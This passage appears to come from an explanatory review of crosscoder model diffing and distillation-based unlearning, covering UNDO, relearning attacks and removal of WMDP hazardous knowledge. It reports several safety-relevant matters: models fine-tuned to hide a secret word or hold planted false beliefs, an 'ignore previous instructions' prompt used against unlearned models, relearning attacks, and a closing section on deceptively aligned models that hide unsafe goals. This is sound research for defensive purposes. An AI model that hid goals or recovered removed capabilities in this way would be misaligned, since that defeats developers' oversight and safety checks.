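
$$\hat h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{dist}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{dist}} + b^{\text{dist}}$$

The feature's strength, $f_j(x)$, is the same for both models, but each model has its own decoder vector $d_j$ for the feature and its own constant $b$. Training brings the rebuilt activations close to the real ones while keeping only a few features active at a time.

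If a feature matters in only one model, its decoder vector in the other should shrink towards zero. The relative norm measures this:

$$r_j = \frac{\|d_j^{\text{dist}}\|}{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{dist}}\|}$$

With made-up numbers, the results might look like this:

| Feature | Size in base model | Size in distilled model | Relative norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying an equation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
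| Checking a result | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Going back after a mistake | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| Answering at once | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

A feature at 0.50 is equally strong in both models, and one near 1 seems to exist only in the distilled model.

A high relative norm doesn't show that a feature does anything, so researchers also intervene on the feature. In steering, they add its decoder vector to the activations while the model generates text. In ablation, they remove its contribution from the activations. If steering produces a behaviour and ablation suppresses it, the feature probably helps cause that behaviour.

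### Reasoning features in distilled Qwen models

In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) applied this method to three of the Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, that DeepSeek distilled from R1. They trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on 400 million tokens, half from reasoning that R1 wrote and half from general text.

Most features had a relative norm near 0.5, and the number of features dropped quickly towards either extreme. Baek and Tegmark asked GPT-4o-mini to label the 100 features with the highest relative norms and the 100 with the lowest. The features most specific to the distilled model included one for self-reflection, where the model notices a possible mistake and often writes "wait", and one for verifying a calculation.

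Steering with a single feature could change how long the distilled model reasoned. When steered with one feature and asked for 5 − 1, the model reasoned at great length, checking the answer with coins, fingers and apples. Steering with another feature made it more direct, and it hardly reconsidered its answer when continuing the sequence 16, 32, 48. These are individual examples, and the paper doesn't report how often steering worked.

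In the ablation test, Baek and Tegmark removed features that were often active on words such as "wait", "therefore" and "alternatively". The distilled model's scores for those words fell sharply, while the base model's barely changed. They take this as evidence that the features drive reasoning in the distilled model but not in the base model. The comparison favours that result, though, because they removed only features with a relative norm above 0.5. By definition, these features have larger decoder vectors in the distilled model, so removing them takes more away from that model.

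Some of the features most specific to the base model were also active on reasoning text. Baek and Tegmark think these features represent only the word "wait", partly because steering with them didn't make the base model correct itself more.

### Steering the base model

In October 2025, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues reported in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* that base models can reason much like their trained versions if given a signal for when to do it. They first sorted 430,122 sentences written by reasoning models into a small number of categories, such as checking an intermediate result, setting a subgoal or going back to try another approach.

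The researchers trained a steering vector for each category of step, which made the base model more likely to continue a solution as the reasoning model had. They also trained one general vector for whatever the reasoning model's solutions had in common. The base model, with its weights unchanged, then solved new problems while the reasoning model read the base model's text and picked which category's vector to apply at each point.

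They measured the result as the share of the performance gap that steering recovered:

$$\frac{\text{steered} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

The MATH500 results follow. The first four reasoning models are DeepSeek's distilled models, and QwQ-32B was trained with reinforcement learning.

| Reasoning model | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
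|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 17.7% | 10.7% |
| Distilled Llama-8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% | 15.8% |
| Distilled Qwen-14B | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58.2% | 8.5% |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57.1% | 9.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% | 12.0% |

The widely quoted 91% therefore comes from the one model trained with reinforcement learning. The four distilled models average 34%, with the two smaller ones far below the two larger ones. On GSM8K, which has easier school problems, steering recovered between 56% and 82% of the gap for three of the distilled models and 58% for QwQ-32B. But the gap for the distilled 32B model was only 2.2 points, and the distilled 1.5B model scored below its base model, so it had no advantage to recover.

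Timing, which the paper's title emphasizes, explains only part of the gain. With QwQ-32B on MATH500, the general vector alone raised the base model's accuracy from 63.4% to 76.8%, nearly two thirds of the total improvement. Adding the category vectors at random moments raised it to 77.8%, and choosing the right step at the right time added another 6.6 points.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, and they suggest that distillation may do the same for smaller models. The MATH500 results support this much better for QwQ-32B than for the distilled models, for which steering never recovered more than about 58% of the gap. Model size can't explain the whole difference, because the distilled 32B model and QwQ-32B were both compared with Qwen2.5-32B. For the two smallest models, they think less clean steering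 directions might explain the low recovery.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Baek and Tegmark argue that distilled models have reasoning features of their own, whereas Venhoff and colleagues argue that the base models already have the reasoning skills. When given repeated attempts, DeepSeek's distilled models solved problems that their base models didn't, which fits Baek and Tegmark's view more easily. The two groups also got opposite results from steering. Venhoff and colleagues greatly improved the larger Qwen base models' performance on MATH500, while Baek and Tegmark couldn't get a base model to correct itself more. But both steering results are weaker evidence than they first appear.

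Baek and Tegmark steered with features from a crosscoder, which is trained to find directions that help reconstruct activations. Those directions aren't necessarily the ones that most affect a model's output. Venhoff and colleagues trained their vectors specifically to affect the output, and those vectors could succeed where the crosscoder features failed. So failure with one set of vectors doesn't show that the base model lacks the ability.

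Success doesn't show that the base model had the ability either, because steering can bring in outside information. Venhoff and colleagues reasonably argue that about 15 vectors can't contain the answers to hundreds of different problems. But while the base model was writing, the reasoning model also chose the category of step and, from several steering strengths, the one whose next token it gave the highest probability. If it chose among eight different tokens at each of 100 steered positions, it could pass on up to 300 bits, far more than the 10 or so needed to specify a whole-number answer from 0 to 999.

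*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) examines a Llama model that had learned from invented documents that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The original model correctly rejected this claim, but accepted it when steered with a feature found by comparing the two models. The original model is very unlikely to have already held this false belief in latent form, so the steering vector probably supplied at least part of it. Elsewhere, the paper treats a similar result for harmful behaviour as a sign that the original model already had a latent capability, but the baking result suggests that this inference is unreliable.

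### How crosscoders create false differences

A crosscoder can also report that a feature is exclusive to one model when both have it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced this to the penalty that keeps the number of active features low. In the original design, each feature costs

$$f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{dist}}\|\right)$$

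so long decoder vectors are expensive. Suppose that $f_j(x)$ is 1, and that the feature contributes a vector of length $a$ to a model's activations. If the penalty has a weight of 1, the crosscoder chooses a decoder length $d$ that minimises

$$(a-d)^2 + d$$

The best choice is $d = a - 0.5$, or zero if $a$ is less than 0.5. A feature with a length of 2 in the distilled model and 0.4 in the base model gets decoder lengths of 1.5 and 0. Its relative norm is 1, as if the base model didn't have the feature, though the true value is 0.83. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

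The crosscoder sometimes splits a shared concept into a base-only feature and a distilled-only feature. If the concept has a length of 1 in both models, these two features together add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single shared feature would add the same amount, so the penalty doesn't favor it. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

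Their check, latent scaling, takes a feature's direction in the fine-tuned model and finds the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations, then divides the base model's multiple by the fine-tuned model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model, and one near 1 means both models have it equally. In the example above, the ratio would be 0.4/2 = 0.2, revealing the weak feature that the crosscoder had set to zero. They applied the check to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder with the original penalty had classified 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, and most of them failed the check.

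An alternative called BatchTopK keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and doesn't penalize the length of decoder vectors. Splitting a concept into two features therefore takes up two of the limited places instead of one. Most of the features that appeared exclusive to the chat model in this crosscoder passed the check.

Baek and Tegmark used the original kind of penalty and published a month before latent scaling came out, so some of their distilled-only features may be present in the base model in a weaker form. They also found that the average relative norm was highest in the 14B comparison, and suggested that larger distilled models have more features of their own. But the average also rises if one model's activations are larger overall, as Minder and colleagues saw in the Gemma chat model. Neither problem affects the steering results for the distilled models.

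Even with better penalties, a crosscoder can't show whether training added a feature or reweighted an existing one. A base model might have a feature for changing one's mind that is active in stories but never in algebra. If distillation makes it active in algebra too, then it is active on algebra text only in the distilled model, and a crosscoder may list it as exclusive to that model. Minder and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new contexts.

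### How crosscoders miss real differences

A crosscoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, so most of its capacity goes to features that occur often in both models. Leaving out a change that affects only a few subjects barely increases the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder can miss it.

Kassem and colleagues measured how often this happens in ten models that fine-tuning had changed in known ways. Some had learned false facts or harmful advice, one was trained to hide a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on strings of numbers. Earlier kinds of crosscoder, including BatchTopK, detected the change in only four to six of the ten.

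Their own version found all ten. It reserves most of its dictionary for features trained to predict how the fine-tuned model's activations differ from the original's. It also trains on each model's own answers to general prompts, which makes small differences easier to detect. When they ran it on two identical copies of a Llama model, every relative norm in the reserved part lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so it produced no false differences.

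This control is useful, but the experimenters knew what each model had learned when they judged whether a feature matched. They also included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text when they had it, though they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference. The method succeeded in all ten cases, but at 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a miss rate of about 25% for such changes.

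Part of the difference between two models may also be missing from the dictionary. Minder and colleagues took the Gemma base model's activations, added what their crosscoder had learned about the chat model, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. This removed 78% of the difference in output probabilities over the first nine tokens they measured, but only 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as all its features together.

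### Comparing models with different architectures

A student often has a different size or design from its teacher, so researchers can't subtract one model's activations from the other's. A crosscoder can still compare them, because it learns a separate decoder for each model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first to use one across architectures, and it changed the design for this purpose by reserving some features for each model and sharing the rest. A reserved feature has no decoder vector in the other model, so training never pushes it to become shared.

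Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one of two simulated models. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than earlier crosscoders did, but it usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts wrongly assigned to one model. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety work, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than investigating a harmless one.

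The relative norm is uninformative for reserved features because the design fixes it at 0 or 1. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each feature, and steered both models with the feature. They counted a feature as more exclusive if the two models then behaved differently.

When they compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, they found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it wrote propaganda when they strengthened the feature and gave a more truthful answer when they reversed it. This feature appeared in every training run, while a Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared in only four of five. Most of the features reserved for one model didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Mishra-Sharma,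 Bricken and colleagues had already noted in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that such features are hard to interpret because they tend to be active on a lot of text and mix several meanings.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had distilled from a newer R1, and found a similar political feature in the distilled model. This comparison can't show whether the feature came from R1 or from Qwen's earlier training, and they make no claim about its origin. Comparing the distilled model with its own base would be more informative, but they report that their method can work poorly on such pairs.

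"Exclusive" in these results describes how a model represents a concept. Llama may contain knowledge of what agreement with the Chinese Communist Party is without having a single direction for it that matches Qwen's.

### Looking for a removed capability

This kind of comparison can disprove a developer's claim to have removed a capability. If researchers find a feature for the capability in the student's activations, and ablating it changes what the student writes about the subject, some of the capability has survived.

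Failing to find a feature in the model after training is much weaker evidence than finding one, and complete shrinkage makes it especially misleading. Suppose unlearning reduces a feature's length from 2 to 0.4. The crosscoder in the earlier example would set the weaker version to zero, so the feature would appear to exist only in the original model. The developer would then mistake suppression for removal, even though the comparison was meant to detect suppression.

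Known detection rates can be used to estimate roughly how much a negative result lowers the probability that a capability survives. Suppose a developer thinks a capability is equally likely to be gone or still there, and uses a method that finds 60% of surviving capabilities and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the probability that the capability survives falls from 50% to about 29%. With a method that finds 75%, it falls to 20%. The true probabilities are probably higher, because Kassem and colleagues tested models that had recently gained something, and a suppressed capability may leave fainter traces.

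The result also depends on the text and layer used to train the crosscoder. A crosscoder trained on general web pages may miss a feature that is active only when someone asks about the mayor of Tarnwick or when a particular cue is in the input. A crosscoder trained on a middle layer may miss a difference that appears later in the network. Even a complete list of features would describe only the activations on the chosen text, and the weights could still hold associations that the text did not trigger.

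Developers can check a negative result by running the same comparison on a model that they know still has the capability, such as a copy trained only to refuse questions about it. If the crosscoder comparison misses the capability there too, the negative result for the student is very weak evidence that the capability is gone. A relearning attack, which briefly fine-tunes the student on the removed material, is a more direct test for what remains because it doesn't require anyone to find the right feature first.

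## Removing a capability by distilling into fresh weights

In a relearning attack, a tester retrains the model and measures how fast a removed capability returns. If the model still contains most of the information it needs, the capability returns quickly, no matter how poorly the model performed beforehand.

The attack also teaches, so even a model that never had the capability will gain some of it. The tester therefore needs to run the same attack on an oracle model, trained from scratch on data that never contained the unwanted material. With made-up scores on a test of the unwanted capability, the comparison might look like this:

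| Model | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 2% | 50% |
| Developer A's model | 2% | 52% |
| Developer B's model | 2% | 85% |

Developer A has removed nearly all of the capability. Much of it must have survived in Developer B's model, because that model regained far more than the attack can produce in a model that never had the capability.

Without the oracle, A's model would look like a failure too, because its score rose by 50 points. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) measures robustness as the decline from the unlearned model's own results before the attack. This is a reasonable way to rank methods under the same attack, but it can't show whether any of them removed the capability.

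A small rise in accuracy after an attack is just as hard to interpret. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tests a distillation method on a model that answers questions about pictures. An attack using 20% of the forgotten pictures raised accuracy on the forgotten material only from 29.3% to 30.6%. To judge how encouraging this is, we need to know how much the same attack would teach a model that had never seen the pictures.

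To check whether unguessable facts have been removed from a model, a tester can fine-tune it on some of them and ask about the others. The fine-tuning supplies no information about those others, so any that the model then recalls must still have been in its weights. Deeb and Roger used this kind of test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), and Lee and colleagues cite it as earlier evidence that existing unlearning methods suppress capabilities without removing them.

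### Matching an oracle's outputs

In June 2025, Lee and colleagues reported what happens when a model's outputs become as good as unlearning could make them, meaning the same as an oracle's. They used small models built on the Gemma 2 architecture and tried to remove two capabilities:

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| To keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| To remove | Korean | Multiplication and division |
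| Model size | 100 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
| Reference model's training | 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean | About 100 million tokens of arithmetic and English |
| Oracle's training | 1 billion tokens of English | The same amount, without multiplication or division |
| Relearning attack | About 8 million tokens | About 2 million tokens |

Each oracle was distilled into two students. One started as a copy of the reference model, which had both capabilities, and the other started from fresh weights. The distillation text included the unwanted material, so both students learned to respond to Korean as badly as the oracle did. By the end, both had a KL divergence from the oracle close to zero.

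The researchers then tried to restore the unwanted capability by training the oracle and both students for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates, tested the models every five steps, and recorded the strongest recovery at each point. The student that started as a copy of the reference model quickly regained the capability, while the fresh student recovered about as slowly as the oracle. The pattern was the same at every learning rate. In the language experiment, this training used less than 1% as much Korean text as the reference model was originally trained on.

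Both students had the same architecture, teacher and distillation text, so the difference must come from their starting weights. The copy also had the advantage of training on an oracle's outputs, which real unlearning methods can only approximate. It matched those outputs almost perfectly but still kept the capability in latent form.

### Why identical outputs can relearn at different speeds

A model with only two weights can show the same effect. It multiplies its input $x$ by both of them:

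$$f = a \cdot b \cdot x$$

If $a = 0$, the output is zero for every input, whatever the value of $b$, so no test of outputs can distinguish a student with $b = 5$ from one with $b = 0.01$.

An attacker now trains both to output 5 when $x = 1$, using the squared loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(f-5)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.01. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (f-5)\,b\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = (f-5)\,a\,x$$

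At the start, $a = 0$ and $f = 0$, so the gradient for $b$ is zero and the gradient for $a$ is $-5b$. The first step raises $a$ to $0.05b$ and the output to $0.05b^2$.

| Value of b | Output before the attack | Output after one step | Steps to reach 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.25 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.000005 | About 150 |

Both students eventually learn the task, but the one with the large $b$ gets a quarter of the way there in a single step.

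The large $b$ is what ordinary training would leave behind. Suppose a reference model starts with $a = 1$ and $b = 5$, and a developer trains it to output zero. The gradient for $a$ is proportional to $b$, and the gradient for $b$ is proportional to $a$, so $a$ changes five times as fast at first. By the time $a$ reaches zero, $b$ has fallen only to about 4.9. The loss is then zero and training stops. A fresh student starts with both weights near zero, and nothing in the teacher's outputs gives it a reason to increase $b$. (The linear students discussed earlier also kept old weights, but only in directions that the training data never reached.)

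This example illustrates the mechanism, but a real network has millions of weights or more, so the example doesn't prove that the mechanism explains the experiment. Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, gives a similar account in a later essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. He thinks most unlearning methods leave the structure behind a capability almost intact, so the attacker's training can reduce its loss most easily by reconnecting the suppressed behaviour to that structure. He acknowledges he has no formal argument for this.

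### Suppressing the teacher before distillation

A developer who already had an oracle would simply deploy it. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the oracle with a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning, which is far cheaper to produce. They tried three methods:

- GradDiff, short for gradient difference, minimises $-L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$, which makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text while keeping it good at the rest.
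- MaxEnt, short for maximum entropy, minimises $L_{\text{uniform}} + L_{\text{retain}}$, which pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability on unwanted text.
- RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, minimises $L_{\text{misdirect}} + L_{\text{preserve}}$, which pushes the model's activations on unwanted text in a random direction and keeps its other activations close to their original values.

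MaxEnt almost completely suppressed the model's Korean. In 100 training steps, it raised the loss on Korean text from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the loss of about 12.45 for a model that gives equal probability to all of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. In arithmetic, ten steps of MaxEnt cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.8% to 1.3%, though accuracy on addition and subtraction also fell, from 87.5% to 79.5%.

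The researchers then distilled each suppressed model into a fresh network of the same design, using the original pretraining text without labels. The student's training text therefore included Korean, but a well-suppressed teacher's probabilities contained very little information about Korean.

When the researchers repeated the 500-step attacks, every distilled student relearned more slowly than its suppressed teacher, and some were nearly as slow as the oracle. The weakest result was for RMU on arithmetic. The RMU teacher still answered 6.8% of multiplication and division problems correctly and had dropped to about 62% on addition and subtraction. The researchers think its poor suppression explains why its student recovered faster.

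A teacher that scores poorly on the unwanted task may still reveal information about it through its outputs. GradDiff raised the loss on Korean above 30, far higher than the loss from giving every token equal probability. If a teacher gives the right token less probability than other plausible tokens, a student could learn from the gap, much as it could identify Tarnwick's mayor from a pattern of refusals. A uniform distribution avoids this problem.

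The team also found a case where distillation failed to protect the student from relearning. They suppressed a small teacher's ability to tell stories involving trees and distilled that teacher into a small student, but the student remained vulnerable. This is probably because a teacher's probabilities on harmless text can reveal an unwanted capability.

The main advantage over training an oracle is that less labelling is needed. To train an oracle, a developer has to find all the unwanted material in the pretraining data, whereas the suppression methods needed labels for less than 0.01% of that data.

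### Damaging the weights instead of replacing them

Training a fresh student costs about as much as pretraining did in these experiments. Lee and colleagues therefore also tested a method called UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, which starts the student from a damaged copy of its suppressed teacher:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta$ stands for a model's weights, $N$ is a set of random starting weights, and $\beta$ sets how strong the noise is. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much of the suppressed model to discard. At $\alpha = 0$ the student is an exact copy of that model, and at $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$ it starts from fresh weights. The developer then distils the suppressed model, as teacher, into the damaged student until the student regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted tasks or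 has gone through the pretraining data once.

In most of the experiments $\beta$ was 0.1, so the formula mainly shrinks the old weights. With $\alpha = 0.6$, for example, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a little noise. In the two-weight model, ignoring the noise, this would cut $b$ from 5 to 2, and the first step of the attack would raise the output to 0.2 instead of 1.25. In these experiments, $\alpha$ mattered much more than $\beta$, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work.

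They measured robustness by where a model fell between ordinary unlearning and an oracle after the attack:

$$\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{oracle}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

$P$ is performance on the unwanted task. If the attack brings the unlearned model to 85%, the oracle to 50% and the UNDO model to 67.5%, UNDO's robustness is 50%.

Higher values of $\alpha$ gave more robustness but required more training to repair the student. In the language experiments, even $\alpha = 0.2$ noticeably improved robustness, which rose roughly in line with compute. In arithmetic, robustness improved little until $\alpha$ reached about 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the oracle's robustness with 60% to 80% of the compute needed to retrain from scratch.

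That figure counts training steps, which only roughly measure compute. Each distillation step also requires running the teacher. If the models are the same size, this adds about a third to the compute per step, on the usual estimate that training on a token takes three times as much compute as running the model on it. But the language experiments used smaller batches for distillation than for pretraining, which reduces the compute per step. The method also requires training the original model, which the developer will usually have done already.

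Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with several methods that need less compute, including two designed to resist relearning. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights that can be changed slightly without much effect on the model's outputs, and RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal representations of the unwanted material. Both deteriorated considerably in the longer attacks. UNDO was the most robust method on both tasks, after 40 steps and after 500.

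### The test on a larger model

The strongest results therefore come from models that are tiny by current standards and have capabilities that are easy to separate. To test a more realistic case, Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained model with about 2 billion parameters. They tried to remove the knowledge covered by the biology and cybersecurity sections of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that indirectly test hazardous knowledge.

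UNDO made the model more resistant to relearning in every configuration, but the model scored 4.88% lower on average on MMLU, a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects. Other methods achieved a similar tradeoff between resistance and MMLU score, so UNDO no longer had the clear advantage it had shown on smaller models.

They think the main cause was too little distillation. Gemma-2-2B originally trained on 2 trillion tokens, and they could afford to distil on only 300 million, or 0.015% as many. They also lacked Google's pretraining data and had to assemble a substitute from web pages, Wikipedia and chatbot conversations. This limited how much they could damage the weights, as the MMLU scores after distillation show:

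| α | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses would score 25%. The researchers settled on $\alpha = 0.25$ with no noise, which leaves each weight at three quarters of its original value. In the two-weight model, that would reduce $b$ from 5 to 3.75, and the first step of the attack would still bring the output to 0.70. The damage was mild, so its modest benefit isn't surprising.

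The explanation is plausible but untested. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the small models needed distillation data equal to 20% to 35% of their pretraining data. The same share for Gemma-2-2B would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what the researchers used. A large AI company could afford this, but the small-model results don't show whether that much data would restore the model's general knowledge without also restoring its hazardous knowledge.

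The WMDP experiment also never used a student with entirely fresh weights. The largest model that Lee and colleagues distilled into fresh weights had 300 million parameters, so they have shown their central result only for small models.

The WMDP tests used a wider range of attacks, varying the data, text length and learning rate. In some, the attacker shrank the model's weights by 5% before fine-tuning. RepNoise was much more vulnerable to these attacks than to the others. A developer who had tried only ordinary fine-tuning would have overestimated how well RepNoise worked, so a claim of removal should rest on tests with several kinds of attack.

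### Roger's objections

Fabien Roger, who co-authored the 2024 paper on unlearning, called the UNDO results underwhelming in a public discussion with the researchers. He had hoped such a method might give nearly perfect robustness for 1% of pretraining compute. UNDO needed about 30% of pretraining compute to reach even 50% robustness, which he called "brutally expensive".

Addie Foote, who worked on the experiments, replied that the percentages were useful mainly for comparing noise levels and that companies may have faster ways to distil. Roger had expected a full distillation to take about a tenth as much compute as pretraining, and both he and Foote were surprised that the two were comparable here. Foote suggested that the researchers might have distilled faster at a temperature other than 1, or that they might have trained the original models too briefly, which would understate the compute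 needed for pretraining.

Lee argued that the tradeoff was nonetheless new, because developers previously had to choose between low-compute suppression and full retraining. He also said that the figures understated the method's robustness, since the attack was strong enough to bring even the arithmetic oracle to 50%. But the robustness formula already uses the oracle's result as its upper limit, so a strong attack doesn't by itself lower UNDO's share of that limit. Roger later accepted that a low-compute, partial version of UNDO could be a useful trial before a company commits to a full distillation run.

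He also objected that suppressing a model and then distilling it might be no different from filtering the data. He thought a model suppressed with RMU roughly produces noise if the text looks harmful and otherwise responds as before. If so, the suppressed teacher acts as a classifier. A developer could instead label a small amount of text, train an ordinary classifier on it, and use that to decide where the student should learn from the original model and where it should train only on noise.

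Foote doubted that the two were equivalent, because the original model can leak the unwanted capability through its predictions on text that the classifier would label harmless. She expected suppression to make small but important changes to those predictions. Roger suspected that RMU would leave the predictions almost unchanged, but said he was only about 60% sure. The team had not run an experiment that could settle the question.

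Lee's main reply was that unlearning needs very few labels. Roger seems to have the better argument here, because the classifier in his scheme also learned from a small labelled sample. Lee also pointed out that suppression lets a developer work on harmful behaviour after it appears, whereas filtering data requires predicting which text will cause it. This is an advantage when a capability arises from a combination of harmless facts, although the developer still has to recognise the behaviour well enough to suppress it.

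The two objections concern whether unlearning is the best way to prepare the teacher's outputs, and whether the benefits of a partly damaged student outweigh its drawbacks. Both are compatible with the finding that a fresh student relearns slowly.

### Distilling back into the original weights

Several other methods use distillation for unlearning but start the student from the original model. In *UNDIAL*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025) train a model on its own outputs after adjusting the logits to suppress the unwanted information. They designed this to avoid the instability of methods that deliberately maximise the loss. Lee and colleagues found UNDO more robust than UNDIAL in their language and arithmetic comparisons.

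*DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) uses as its teacher an ordinary model given an instruction, such as to answer as if it had never heard of Harry Potter. The student is the same model without the instruction, and it learns to match the teacher's highest logits for the first token of each answer. Removing knowledge of the Harry Potter books took only 100 questions about them, totaling 1,319 tokens, plus a similar number of ordinary questions.

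On 500 questions about Harry Potter, the overlap between Llama-3.2-3B's answers and the correct ones fell from 40.0 to 6.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, while its MMLU score hardly changed. Zhong and colleagues then prompted both models to ignore any previous instructions. The teacher's overlap rose from 4.5 to 37.6, while the student's rose only from 6.0 to 7.3.

This shows that distillation made the refusal part of the model, but it is weak evidence of removal. The student had no earlier instruction, so the prompt telling it to ignore one had nothing to cancel. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to establish whether a model has lost its knowledge or merely refuses to answer. Lee and colleagues' copied student relearned quickly even after matching an oracle, so a method that teaches the original model how to begin its answers should count as suppression until it withstands a relearning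 attack.

Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, come closer to imitating an oracle. They train two small models, $q$ without the unwanted data and $p$ with it, and use the difference between their logits to correct those of the large model $P$:

$$\hat\ell = \ell_P + \alpha\,(\ell_q - \ell_p)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction and is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in UNDO. If $q$ assigns a token a much lower probability than $p$ does, the correction lowers that token's probability. The three models can run together, or the developer can distil their combined output back into the large model.

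Merchant and Levy's distilled model revealed no more of the forgotten information under repeated sampling than a model retrained without it. They also report that distillation gradients spread through the whole network and peak in the middle layers, where earlier research suggests models often store facts. They take this as a sign that distillation does more than patch the final layers. But gradients only show where training pushes the weights, so they can't establish what remains afterwards. In the two-weight model, training towards zero sends gradients to both $a$ and $b$, and $b$ still ends up at 4.9.

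Repeated sampling can't distinguish $b = 5$ from $b = 0.01$ either. Both methods may still be adequate for a developer who keeps the weights private and mainly wants to stop a model from reciting copyrighted text. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune them, so resistance to relearning matters much more.

### Whether removal can be cheap

Lee's *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, which he describes as a personal view, concludes that robust unlearning after training may not be possible with a reasonable amount of compute. He argues that a network learns weights that are useful for prediction, and that the same weights support many abilities. If so, removing one ability means rebuilding much of the structure it shares with the others, and the compute required rises with the amount to rebuild. He suspects that no method that uses little compute will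 work, at least until the largest models are sparse and fully interpretable.

On this view, removing a capability requires severely damaging the weights. The developer then has to restore the wanted abilities and check that the unwanted one doesn't return under attack.

The experiments show that several low-compute methods failed against a strong attack and that matching outputs can't guarantee removal even in the ideal case, but they don't show that every low-compute method must fail. Korean made up half of the reference model's training text, so it probably affected a large part of the network. A narrow piece of knowledge might be easier to isolate, though that isn't a safe assumption for a dangerous skill that draws on a lot of ordinary science.

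Later work also suggests that lower-compute unlearning methods can still improve. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) supplements existing methods with MCU, which is based on the minor components of a model's internal representations. On the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP and on one other dataset, models with MCU regained less of the unwanted knowledge under attack than models without it, and their MMLU scores stayed about the same or improved. This doesn't refute Lee, because regaining less than without MCU is a weaker result than regaining knowledge as slowly as an oracle.

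Lee sees more promise in preparing for removal during the original training. One such method, gradient routing, confines what the model learns about a chosen subject to a small set of parameters, so the developer has to decide in advance what might need removing. He also argues that distillation is a good opportunity for removal because many companies already distil their models before release. For them, suppressing the capability in the teacher first would add little to the cost, provided the student starts from fresh weights rather than another pretrained model.

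His most ambitious suggestion, which he says is speculative, applies to deceptively aligned models, which behave safely while retaining an unsafe goal. He thinks distilling such a model's safe outputs into a fresh student would improve the chances of getting a model that is actually safe, because the student would learn the behaviour without inheriting the structure behind the goal. As support, he cites experiments in which hidden traits passed through unrelated data only when teacher and student shared starting weights.

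No experiment in the paper tests this. The researchers could identify, suppress and measure the Korean and multiplication capabilities, but a developer may not know that a deceptive goal exists. The teacher might also behave unsafely in situations that the distillation data include, and the student would then learn that behaviour. Even if every output in the data were safe, the student would still have to generalise to new situations, and the same outputs could be consistent with more than one goal.

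## How traits pass through unrelated training data

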